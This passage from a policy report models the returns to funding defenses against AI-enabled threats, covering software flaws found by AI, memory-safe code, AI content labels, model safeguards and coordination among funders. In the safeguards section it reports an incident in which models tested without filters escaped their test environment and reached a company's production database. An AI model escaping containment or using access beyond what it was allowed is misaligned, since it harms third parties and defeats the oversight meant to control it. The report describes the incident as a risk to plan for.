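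When security does come first, the returns are close to linear. Adoption by the 15% of networks that carry traffic for others adds at least 6 points, adoption by about half of all networks adds about 24, and full adoption could add about 40. These figures come from slightly different sets of attackers, so the curve is only approximate, but it shows no sign of a threshold near full coverage. The calculation with four random networks is too pessimistic, probably because these simulations start with the networks that carry the most traffic.

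Adoption can also harm bystanders. In one of the simulated attacks, an internet provider switches to a longer route because it is secure. A Polish company that buys service from that provider hasn't adopted the system. It sees only that its usual route has become longer, so it chooses the attacker's route. Such cases were less common than cases where bystanders benefited, and they can't happen when networks rank security last.

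Path validation can therefore bring benefits before adoption is near-universal, but in practice it might not. Lychev and colleagues think operators may not put security first until most networks have switched, because before then a strict preference for secure routes can disrupt traffic and lose revenue. A funder might achieve more by reducing these risks for operators than by signing up more networks.

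Origin authentication is already in wide use. *pqRPKI* (2026) counted 319,186 signed origin records on August 13, 2025. The count doesn't measure what share of addresses have a record or what share of networks check them. Protection depends on both, which could make returns convex at low coverage. But a large network that rejects false routes also protects the smaller ones that connect through it, so a few well-placed adopters can protect many others.

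### Finding and fixing software flaws

An attacker may need only one flaw to break into a program, so the value of fixing a flaw depends on how many others remain. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) recounts security researcher Dan Geer's point that each fix makes a program noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but one more fix is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense.

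Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. If *r* flaws remain, the chance that the attacker finds none of them is 0.9 to the power *r*. The table shows that chance for a program that starts with 20 flaws and one that starts with 1,000.

| Share of flaws fixed | Attacker shut out, 20 flaws at first | Attacker shut out, 1,000 flaws at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | Almost 0% |
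| 50% | 35% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 81% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both curves are convex, but only the second has a serious threshold. In the program with 1,000 flaws, almost all the benefit comes from the last 50 fixes. So even if flaws are dense, fixing them is worthwhile for anyone who can fix nearly all of them. Better attack tools raise the threshold. With ten flaws left, an attacker who has a 10% chance of finding each one finds none of them 35% of the time, but an attacker who has a 30% chance finds none only 3% of the time.

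Researchers disagreed about the density of software flaws long before AI could search for them. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos describe Eric Rescorla's study of two web servers, in which people kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, as if the supply were not running down. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 15 releases of the operating system OpenBSD over 7.5 years and found that reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent. The median flaw still survived for at least 2.6 years, and new code kept adding flaws.

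Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say they have settled the dispute with a program that provably contains infinitely many flaws. The proof is sound because the program writes new faulty modules each time it runs, but it has little bearing on how many flaws remain in a browser whose developers are trying to remove them.

AI has since produced much better evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in version 148 of its Firefox browser. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more that Mozilla fixed in version 150. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla nevertheless argues that flaws are sparse. It says attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that automated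 tools had missed, but if a machine can find every flaw that a skilled person can, defenders can find them first and eventually run out of them.

Mozilla's experience could also support the opposite view, since the second search found twelve times as many flaws as the first. But the second search used a better model and may have been more thorough, so the difference doesn't indicate how many flaws are left. Showing that flaws are running out would require several equally thorough searches, each finding fewer than the last.

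Curl, a small program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, is a useful test because people had already searched its code thoroughly. In May, Mythos examined 178,000 lines and reported five flaws, but curl's developers confirmed only one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, explained that earlier AI tools had found more because they came first, when the easy flaws were still there, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開*. This suggested that curl had few flaws left.

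Curl still had plenty of flaws after years of inspection, though perhaps not many serious ones. Later that month, other AI tools had found 11 confirmed flaws by halfway through a single release cycle, matching a record from 2016 (Security.NL, *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*). In October, about ten reports were arriving per day and 13 confirmed flaws were waiting for a fix (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). On November 5, an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 more claimed flaws in one email, rating 44 as low severity and one as medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

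Other searches also suggest that flaws are dense. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, describes a team at Arizona State University that tried to match the 479 flaws Mythos had reportedly found in the core of the Linux operating system. Using older models, the team found about 300. Better workflows raised that to about 600, and training on past flaws raised it to about 1,000. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 new flaws in 3,915 open-source projects, or about 3.6 per project. Both counts come from people with a stake in reporting large numbers, but the Arizona result is hard to explain if Mythos had found most of the flaws in the Linux core.

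The threshold depends on how many flaws attackers would find and use, which may be far fewer than the number that exist. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite estimates that attackers ever exploit only about 3% to 6% of published flaws. The Next Web reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and that attackers had apparently exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that attackers were no more or less likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than others in the first half of 2026.

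Those figures are reassuring, but they cover only a few months, and defenders may have fixed many of the flaws before attackers could use them. AI also seems to find flaws that could do more damage. Kovacs (2026) reports a Google analysis in which AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

Some evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. The maintainer of HAProxy, which distributes internet traffic among servers, has seen people report the same flaw several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. If attackers use similar tools, they will tend to find what defenders have already found. Defenders then need to remove only the flaws that widely available tools can find, which is a much lower threshold than removing every flaw, at least until the tools improve.

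### Finding flaws is cheaper than fixing them

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* estimates that the first Firefox search cost between $255 and $2,545 per flaw that Mozilla accepted. Even at the higher price, a $6.5 million grant would pay to find about 2,500 flaws. Fixing flaws also takes people, and over 100 contributed code to the Firefox fixes, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026).

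*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that the number of known flaws left unfixed now matters more than the number still undiscovered. It cites data on flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which organizations had the most reason to fix. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover organizations that install fixes and may not apply to the developers who write them.

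Sistany argues that the flaws left over also tend to be worse than average, because organizations do the easiest fixes first. A flaw in how two parts of a system trust each other is hard to fix, and it is valuable to an attacker because it exposes everything built on top of it. He admits exceptions, such as flaws that are easy both to fix and to exploit. If he is mostly right, fixing 60% of flaws removes less than 60% of the danger, which makes the curve more convex than it would be if every flaw were equally dangerous.

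Rushing fixes can also do damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that hurried fixes may have contributed to recent outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. It also reports that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. The workload may be more manageable than that count suggests. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that part of the rise earlier in the year came from databases adding old records, and that the small share of flaws needing urgent action had held steady.

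The benefit of defense spending can follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that each repeat of the same search adds fewer new findings than the last, because the easy ones are gone. Coverage is therefore concave in spending, while the benefit is convex in coverage, and the two together can produce the S-shape. Suppose that each round of work finds and fixes 30% of the remaining flaws. For the program with 1,000 flaws, the chance of keeping the attacker out is still close to zero after five rounds, about 6% after ten, 62% after fifteen and 92% after twenty. For the program with 20 flaws, it is already 71% after five rounds.

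A funder facing programs of the first kind should clean up a few important ones thoroughly and leave the others. For programs of the second kind, spreading the money does little harm. Evidence from 2026 suggests that large programs are closer to the first kind than many people believed, but nobody has shown that any large program is nearly free of serious flaws.

### Memory-safe code

Developers can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. In the Firefox search, the AI repeatedly tried an attack method that had worked for outside researchers years earlier. Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to prevent it, and every attempt failed.

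The largest experiment of this sort concerns memory safety. In older languages such as C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, which attackers can use to take control. Rust, a newer language, automatically prevents most of these mistakes. Google has been writing more and more of Android in Rust and other memory-safe languages.

This defense doesn't have a high threshold, because flaws became much less common before Google had replaced nearly all the old code. The security company blog ThreatDown reports that Google counted 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, a fall of 62%. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over six years. It dropped below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), even though Android still contains plenty of C and C++.

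The benefit grows gradually because each new piece of safe code avoids its own mistakes, whatever language the rest of the program uses. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, estimates that Android's Rust code has about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. With so few flaws to count, the true rate could be several times higher, and people have had much longer to look for flaws in the old code. But even a rate five times higher would be a thousandth of the C and C++ rate.

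Early spending on safe code may even do more good than later spending. Google concentrates on new code, where it finds prevention especially effective, and leaves much of the old code as it is. Programmers have to learn Rust, which is a modest start-up cost, but the safer code then seems to save money. Rust changes at Google are in review for about 25% less time, and developers undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

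Risk may not fall in proportion to the number of flaws. Vander Stoep argues that when flaws are common, attackers can chain several together to get past other defenses, so removing flaws also makes those defenses more effective. That would make returns somewhat convex. Mozilla says that it can't halt other work to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaws. The evidence that memory-safety flaws have gradually declined is strong, though it comes mainly from one company that wants the project to succeed. There is much less evidence on how many attacks the change has prevented.

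### Labels for AI-generated content

Labeling only some AI-generated images and text can make people worse at judging what they see, because they may take a missing label as a sign that an item is genuine. Psychologists call the general form of this the implied truth effect.

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported the effect in 2020. They showed 5,271 people true and false news headlines, and part of the group saw fact-checkers' warnings on some of the false ones. Compared with people who saw no warnings, this group believed the false headlines with warnings slightly less and the false headlines without warnings slightly more. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in what they would share online. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026)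 notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

The effect can create a threshold below which labels do harm. Suppose that 20% of the images in a feed are fakes, and that readers think the platform labels 80% of fakes. By Bayes' rule, they should put the chance that an unlabeled image is fake at 0.2 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5%, compared with 20% if there were no labels. Readers then trust every unlabeled fake about 15 percentage points more than before. If a label lowers trust in a fake by *m* points, and the platform really labels a share *c* of fakes, average trust in fakes falls by

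*c*·*m* − (1 − *c*)·15

By this formula, labels do net harm at low coverage. Labels that lower trust by 60 points start to help once they cover 20% of fakes. Labels that lower trust by 30 points need to cover a third, and those that lower it by only 10 points need to cover 60%. The harm comes from readers overestimating coverage, so it should shrink if they know how much the platform misses. The formula leaves out the benefit that readers also trust genuine unlabeled images more.

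Recent studies suggest that an AI label may have only a modest effect on the item that carries it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a text on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw it with an AI label. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages persuaded people almost equally well whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody. *m* may therefore be small, in which case labels would have to cover a large share of fakes before they did more good than harm.

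These experiments can't settle the question, because they mostly measure how a label affects the labeled item. Other work suggests that the surrounding items matter a great deal. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes a study in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Being told that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the profiles were a mix of AI and human writing.

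AI labels also don't indicate whether content is false, yet they lower trust even in true headlines, according to earlier research reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). Labeling every AI-generated image could therefore lead people to distrust accurate ones, while a real photograph with a false caption would carry no label and might gain credibility.

Labeling only some fakes can be worse than labeling none, but the best evidence for this concerns fact-checkers' warnings, and nobody has measured the threshold for AI labels on a real platform. Pennycook's second experiment suggests a cheaper approach than labeling nearly all fakes. If publishers and camera makers attach proof of origin to genuine images, readers have less reason to assume that images without it are genuine.

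### Safeguards on closed models

Companies that keep their AI models on their own servers can train them to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use them, and close the accounts of those who misuse them. These safeguards don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that monitoring by AI companies will become increasingly irrelevant as more people run powerful models themselves.

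This is a weakest-link defense that works only for a limited time. When the best closed model gains a dangerous ability, open-weight models may still lack it, so safeguards can keep it from most attackers for a while. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by about four months. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for two models on cyber tasks. That is a very small sample, and the lag could differ for other abilities, such as help with biology.

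Within that period, the benefit of safeguards has a steep threshold in how many companies have them. Suppose that four companies reach a dangerous ability one month apart, and that an open-weight model matches it four months after the first. If all four have good safeguards, attackers wait four months. If only the second company lacks them, attackers wait one month, so three companies with safeguards can delay attackers no longer than the first company would alone.

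Safeguards also have to cover what happens inside the companies. Sistany describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI tested two models without the filters that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, to measure their full ability. The models escaped the test environment and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even perfect safeguards on the public version would not have prevented this.

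Once safeguards have full coverage, spending more on them can't extend the delay past the point when open-weight models catch up. The value of the delay depends on how people use it, and Mozilla, for example, used it well. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos to a small group of organizations because it considered a wide release unwise, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before most attackers could get an equally capable model.

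Most organizations are slower. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were exploiting, so many would probably still be vulnerable when an open-weight model arrived, even though four months is nearly three times the 43-day median for a full fix. Work that takes years, such as replacing old industrial equipment, would have to start well before the four months began.

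Model safeguards delay harm and give defenders time to prepare, so safeguards and preparation are each worth more when combined with the other. If defenders don't use that time, most of the harm is only postponed. Companies already pay for their own safeguards, so a foundation would probably do more good by helping defenders prepare, provided that every company at the frontier has safeguards good enough to create a delay.

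The table compares the five defenses.

| Defense | Source of the threshold | Shape of the curve | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure internet routing | Every network on a route must adopt path validation and prefer secure routes | Roughly linear if networks put security first, nearly flat if they don't | Moderate: detailed simulations, but on a 2012 map, and one survey of operators |
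| Finding and fixing flaws | One unfixed flaw may be enough for an attacker | Convex in the share fixed; S-shaped in spending when flaws are dense | Moderate that flaws are common, weak on how many of them attackers would use |
| Memory-safe code | None for the number of flaws, though attackers can chain flaws together | Roughly linear, perhaps with larger gains early on | Strong for flaw counts at one company, weak for attacks prevented |
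| Labels for AI content | People trust unlabeled items more | Harmful at low coverage, then rising | Good for fact-checkers' warnings, limited for AI labels |
| Safeguards on closed models | One capable model without safeguards is enough | Close to a step in the number of companies covered, with a limit set by the open-weight lag | Moderate for the lag, weak for how well defenders use the time |

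## When the threshold is unknown or several funders share it

The argument for concentrating a budget assumes that the funder knows roughly where each threshold lies and that nobody else will make up a shortfall. Both assumptions are often wrong. The Sentinel Bio paper says there is nothing special about exactly 80% coverage of DNA providers, and an outside funder can only guess how small a crew can keep a power station running.

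### How uncertainty turns a step into a curve

If a defense has step-shaped returns and the funder doesn't know the threshold, the expected return on a grant of *x*, as a share of the full benefit, is the probability that the threshold is at or below *x*. For example, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between $40 million and $60 million, a grant of $45 million has a 25% chance of success, $50 million has a 50% chance, and $60 million is certain to work.

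The actual returns are still a step, but a funder who doesn't know the threshold has to decide using expected returns, which form a curve. The curve gets steeper as spending rises, as long as higher thresholds are more likely than lower ones, and it flattens once they become less likely. So a defense with a sharp threshold can have diminishing expected returns over most of its range.

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on five defenses. If the funder knows that each has a threshold of $50 million, funding two of them brings two successes, while splitting the money evenly among all five achieves nothing. If the funder knows only that each threshold lies between $10 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely, then each threshold has a 50% chance of being below $100 million, and the chance that a grant of *x* million dollars is enough is log₁₀(*x*/10)/2.

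| Defenses funded | Grant to each | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | $50 million | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | $33.3 million | 26% | 0.78 |
| 4 | $25 million | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5 | $20 million | 15% | 0.75 |

Almost no case for concentrating remains. The even split achieves 95% as much as the best plan, and putting everything into one defense is the worst of the five plans. The uncertainty also reduces the expected successes under the best plan from two to 0.80.

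Benefit per dollar on this curve is highest at about $27 million, which is 2.718 times the lowest possible threshold. Raising the top of the range from $1 billion to $10 billion would make every grant less likely to succeed but wouldn't change this minimum effective scale. How thinly a funder can spread money therefore depends on the least the defenses might cost.

Whether the five thresholds are related affects the risk but not the expected totals. If all five defenses have the same unknown threshold, the even split has a 15% chance of completing all of them and an 85% chance of completing none.

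### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt defends this way of describing ignorance in a series of posts on prioritizing research for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considers problems that stay unsolved until total spending on them reaches a threshold that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. His rough test is that no range from some amount to ten times that amount should hold more than 30% of the probability. The example above puts 50% in each of two such ranges, so it describes someone who knows more about the threshold than his test allows.

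If someone this uncertain plots their probabilities against cost on a logarithmic scale, the result should be a wide, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat line, which in his example is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. If the line runs from *a* to *b*, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is

ln(*z*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

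Each doubling of spending then adds the same chance of success, and the chance added by one more dollar is proportional to 1/*z*. In the example, an extra million dollars adds about 1.1 percentage points when a defense has $20 million and 0.2 points when it has $100 million. This is the logarithmic rule that justifies looking for neglected problems, so that rule can hold in expectation even when every problem is all or nothing.

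Cotton-Barratt makes a separate argument about whole fields. He supposes that a field has many unrelated problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. If about as many problems cost $10 million each as cost $1 million each, solving the first group costs about ten times as much as solving the second, for roughly the same benefit. Returns to the field are then roughly logarithmic even in hindsight, although each problem yields its benefit only once it is solved.

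The logarithmic rule holds fairly well even if people choose problems badly. Cotton-Barratt modeled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under the rule, an extra dollar should do a fifth as much good after 1,000 units of spending as after 200. When he assumed that researchers know nothing about difficulty and work on all the problems at once, it did about a quarter as much good.

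Drug development provides suggestive evidence of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt points out that newly approved drugs in the United States have accumulated at a roughly steady rate while spending on finding them has grown exponentially. He accepts that this may have other causes, and he expects the rule of logarithmic returns to break down at the very start and end of a field. The rule also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, so it doesn't fit a field whose value depends mostly on crossing one large threshold.

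The same smoothing can happen inside a single organization. Suppose a nonprofit has three projects that cost $10 million each and prevent 9, 6 and 3 units of harm, but only once they are complete. It does the best project first, so its returns form a staircase in which each step is smaller than the last. But a project that is nearly funded may have some chance of going ahead, just as a factory with a minimum order of 1,000 masks might accept an order for 900. If that chance grows in proportion to the money, the staircase becomes three straight slopes, each gentler than the one before. An extra dollar then never prevents more expected harm than the previous one.

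A donor usually doesn't know how much the nonprofit will get from other people, which smooths the steps further. If other gifts are equally likely to total anything from nothing to $20 million, a gift of $1 million has a 5% chance of completing the first project and a 5% chance of completing the second. On average it prevents 0.75 units of harm, and a gift of $10 million prevents exactly ten times as much. But this averaging works only if the organization has several projects and some money already coming in. With one project and no other donors, the donor has to fund the whole first step alone.

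### How good the estimate has to be

There is again a case for concentrating when the funder can estimate the threshold within a narrow range. The table shows the expected number of successes from the same $100 million when the funder's best guess for each defense's threshold is $50 million, assuming the probability is spread evenly across the range on a log scale.

| Range for the threshold | 1 funded | 2 funded | 3 funded | 4 funded | 5 funded |
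|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $50 million | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $25 million to $100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| $17 million to $150 million | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| $10 million to $250 million | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.08 |

If the guess is right to within a factor of two, an even split still achieves nothing. If it could be wrong by a factor of three, an even split achieves about two fifths as much as the best plan, and if it could be wrong by a factor of five, almost as much. These results don't depend much on the assumption that the probabilities are flat. They are similar if the estimate is bell-shaped on the same logarithmic scale, centered on $50 million, with a 90% chance that the threshold is between $10 million and $250 million. The best plan is then to fund three defenses, which gives 1.02 expected successes, compared with 0.87 for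 funding all five.

The estimated threshold must also be well above each defense's share of an even split to justify concentrating the money. If the funder is sure that every threshold lies between $5 million and $15 million, five grants of $20 million complete all five defenses.

A reliable lower limit on the threshold can justify concentrating spending even when the range of possible thresholds is wide. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another part with a large, predictable cost. If every defense needs $50 million of equipment before an unknown amount of further work, the threshold could be anywhere from $50 million to $5 billion. In that case, putting the whole budget into one defense gives a 15% chance of success, while any even split gives no chance.

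The logarithmic model suits one-off problems such as a research question or a campaign for a new law. It is less suitable for known tasks that are repeated many times. Cotton-Barratt excludes these, giving the example of providing a laptop to every child. Several defenses against AI-enabled threats are closer to these repeated tasks. For example, a funder can look up the price of a respirator and calculate the cost of equipping every worker in a service, which is an upper limit on the threshold.

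Suppose that equipping everyone costs $50 million and the cost rises in proportion to coverage. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any level of coverage from zero to 100%, expected returns rise in proportion to spending, and funding any number of defenses from two to five yields two expected successes. If the funder also knows that nothing works below 50% coverage, funding two still yields two expected successes, funding three yields one, and funding four or five yields none. Not knowing the required coverage therefore weakens the case for concentrating much less than not knowing the cost. A funder may well not know whether a mandate for DNA screening would take $2 million of advocacy or $200 million, but would probably know that a power station can't run on a tenth of its staff.

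### Pilots and staged commitments

Funders often run a small pilot before they commit to a large program, but a pilot below the threshold can mislead them. Suppose a defense has a 50% chance of working once spending reaches $50 million and a 50% chance of never working. A $10 million pilot will show no effect in either case, so the chance that the full program works is still 50%. A funder who expects returns in proportion to spending would take the result as strong evidence that the defense doesn't work, and might drop a program that would have worked at full scale.

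Some pilots are informative because they cross the threshold on a small scale. If the threshold is a share of the people in a group, the funder can cover nearly everybody in one small group. For example, giving respirators to the whole crew of one power station tests whether the station keeps running, which the funder couldn't learn by equipping a tenth of the crew at ten stations. This works best when the group is fairly isolated. Visitors can still bring infections into a town where everyone wears masks, and complete DNA screening in one small country would show little if attackers could order from abroad.

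Other pilots measure something that changes even when spending is below the threshold. Trial orders show how often a DNA provider catches dangerous sequences, even if few other providers screen. A test of air filters can show how much they cut transmission in a school, even if *R* in the surrounding city stays well above 1. A manager can find the minimum crew for a service by running a drill with fewer people. These pilots don't show the full benefit, but each helps locate the threshold or estimate the cost of reaching it.

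An informative pilot is valuable because the funder can stop after a bad result. Suppose a program costs $50 million, has a 40% chance of working, and would be worth $100 million to the funder if it did. Paying for everything at once loses $10 million on average. If the first $5 million instead buys a test that reliably shows whether the program will work, the funder pays the other $45 million only 40% of the time. The average cost falls to $23 million, and the average net gain is $17 million. If the test falls below the threshold and can't detect anything, the funder spends the $5 million without learning whether the program will work.

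If success would have been obvious, spending without success rules out every threshold below the amount already spent. Cotton-Barratt shows that the chance of success from one more dollar is then 1/(*z*·ln(*b*/*z*)), where *z* is the amount spent so far and *b* is the highest possible threshold. In the five-defense example, this chance falls until spending on a defense reaches about $370 million.

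A funder in that example can do a little better by working on one defense at a time, stopping as soon as it succeeds, and giving up after about $33 million if it doesn't. The first $33 million has a 26% chance of success. If it fails, another $33 million on the same defense has only a 20% chance, so starting a new one is better. Over many such defenses, this rule yields about 0.88 successes per $100 million, compared with 0.80 when the funder fixes four equal grants in advance. The improvement is small because the funder learns from each stage only whether the defense has succeeded yet, and a test that locates the threshold would help much more.

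Funding a project in stages also has drawbacks. A grantee with money for only one year may struggle to hire good people or order equipment that takes two years to build. If the work already done would lose most of its value when funding stops, the funder should promise the later payments in advance and state which results would lead it to cancel them.

### When several funders pay for one defense

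A defense's threshold applies to its total funding from all sources. If a defense needs $50 million and other funders have given $45 million, a further $5 million produces the entire benefit. The same grant achieves nothing if the others have given $20 million or the full $50 million.

A funder who spreads money thinly may therefore be doing no harm. Suppose five funders have $100 million each and five defenses each have a threshold of $50 million. If every funder gives $20 million to every defense, each defense receives $100 million and all of them succeed. If every funder instead splits its money between the same two defenses, those two get $250 million each and the other three get nothing. The argument for concentrating holds only if the combined budget is too small to bring every defense to its threshold and each funder knows what the others plan.

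A threshold public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped pay for it, but only once contributions reach a minimum. There are usually two stable outcomes. In one, the members contribute just enough, and nobody wants to give less because the good would not be provided. In the other, nobody contributes, because no single contribution would be enough.

Refunds make the first outcome easier to reach. Suppose a funder is considering giving the last $5 million of a $50 million project and believes there is a probability *p* that others will contribute the remaining $45 million. If the gift is nonrefundable, it is worthwhile only if the project is worth more than $5 million/*p* to the funder, which is $50 million when *p* is 10%. If the gift is refunded when the total falls short, the project only has to be worth more than $5 million, whatever *p* is. A conditional pledge,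 which commits the funder to pay only if the others bring the total to a stated amount, has the same effect, and the money can earn interest in the meantime. With either arrangement, a funder may still hold back in the hope that somebody else will pay.

Crowdfunding websites use rules of this kind, but many of their projects still fail. In *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) cite figures showing that about 56% of Kickstarter projects were missing their targets in August 2013. They suspected that having too many similar projects was part of the problem and tested this in a laboratory, where donors lost any money they gave to a project that fell short. When donors had four indistinguishable projects to choose from instead of one, they gave less in total and completed fewer projects.

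The difficulty disappeared when one of the four projects was clearly better than the rest. Featuring one of four equal projects on the screen seemed to help somewhat, but most of the differences were not statistically reliable. When the project that stood out was slightly worse than the others, donors mostly ignored it, although they would have done better if they had all chosen it. Corazzini and colleagues also ran a version in which the group could afford all four projects, and total giving was no higher.

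The largest funder may therefore strongly influence which defenses get enough money. *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, by Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, reports related experiments in which groups tended to settle on the option their wealthiest member preferred. If the OpenAI Foundation announced which defenses it meant to complete, smaller funders would know where their money could help reach a threshold.

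Funders could also give their money to a common fund that chooses projects for them. Corazzini and Reggiani tested this and found that a common fund raised both total giving and the number of successful projects, but only when it was formally bound to support projects that benefited the group. Without that rule, donors gave less and coordinated worse than they did with no common fund.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

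Refunds and pledges are simplest when everyone knows the threshold. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know it. They had climate tipping points in mind but didn't tell this to the 400 German students who took part.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

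When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it, and the average total was 151. In another version, the computer picked the threshold at random between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. The average total fell to 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to fail, and the tenth had a 7% chance of success. Players who knew the threshold nearly always kept their pledges, while 82% of those who didn't gave less than they had promised.

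Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold.

The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to the player who buys it. When the threshold is known and the group total is exactly 150, withholding one chip costs a player €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, the player gets back €0.20 for an expensive chip that costs €1. That chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group would do best to contribute 200, but each player does better by contributing less.

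Buying an expensive chip is worthwhile only when the range of possible thresholds is no wider than *X*/(*c* − *b*), where *X* is the loss, *c* is the cost of the chip, and *b* is the amount each chip pays to every player. Here that is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 300 more students in three new versions of the game.

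| Possible thresholds | Total that guarantees success | Average total | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 151 | 8 succeeded |
| 145–155 | 155 | 154 | 4 certain to succeed, 6 with a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | 160 | 117 | All failed |
| 135–165 | 165 | 113 | All failed |
| 100–200 | 200 | 77 | 9 failed, 1 with a 7% chance |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold's range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts. These groups failed even when the threshold was within 7% of its expected value, whereas in the table for a single funder, a guess within a factor of two was enough to favor concentrating. An estimate good enough for one funder to choose between defenses may therefore be far too vague to keep a group of self-interested funders cooperating.

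The exact cutoff is specific to this game, and other experiments show a milder effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute over ten rounds, so that players could see whether others kept their word. Groups had a 90% chance of success when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42% chance when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. The groups facing the uncertain threshold gave just 15% less in total.

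Other groups received a better estimate of the threshold halfway through. When it narrowed the range to $84–$156, their probability of success was 38%, no better than without it. When it narrowed the range to $108–$132, players gave significantly more in the later rounds and their probability of success was 61%, although with ten groups per version the improvement in success could have been due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the $108–$132 range reached $132, which would have guaranteed success. The average group fell short of it by less than $2 per player.

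Hurlstone and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a group had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game. This requirement made groups modestly more likely to reach the final target, so milestones may help funders coordinate as well as limit their losses. It is less clear whether people also need to know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies that compare thresholds with known and unknown probabilities. Some found that groups did better when they knew the probabilities, and others found no significant difference.

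These results apply best to governments and companies that mainly count their own losses. A foundation that cares about harm to anyone would count the full €2 from an extra chip and buy it. Foundations with different priorities may still leave others to pay for the shared defense while they fund something else.

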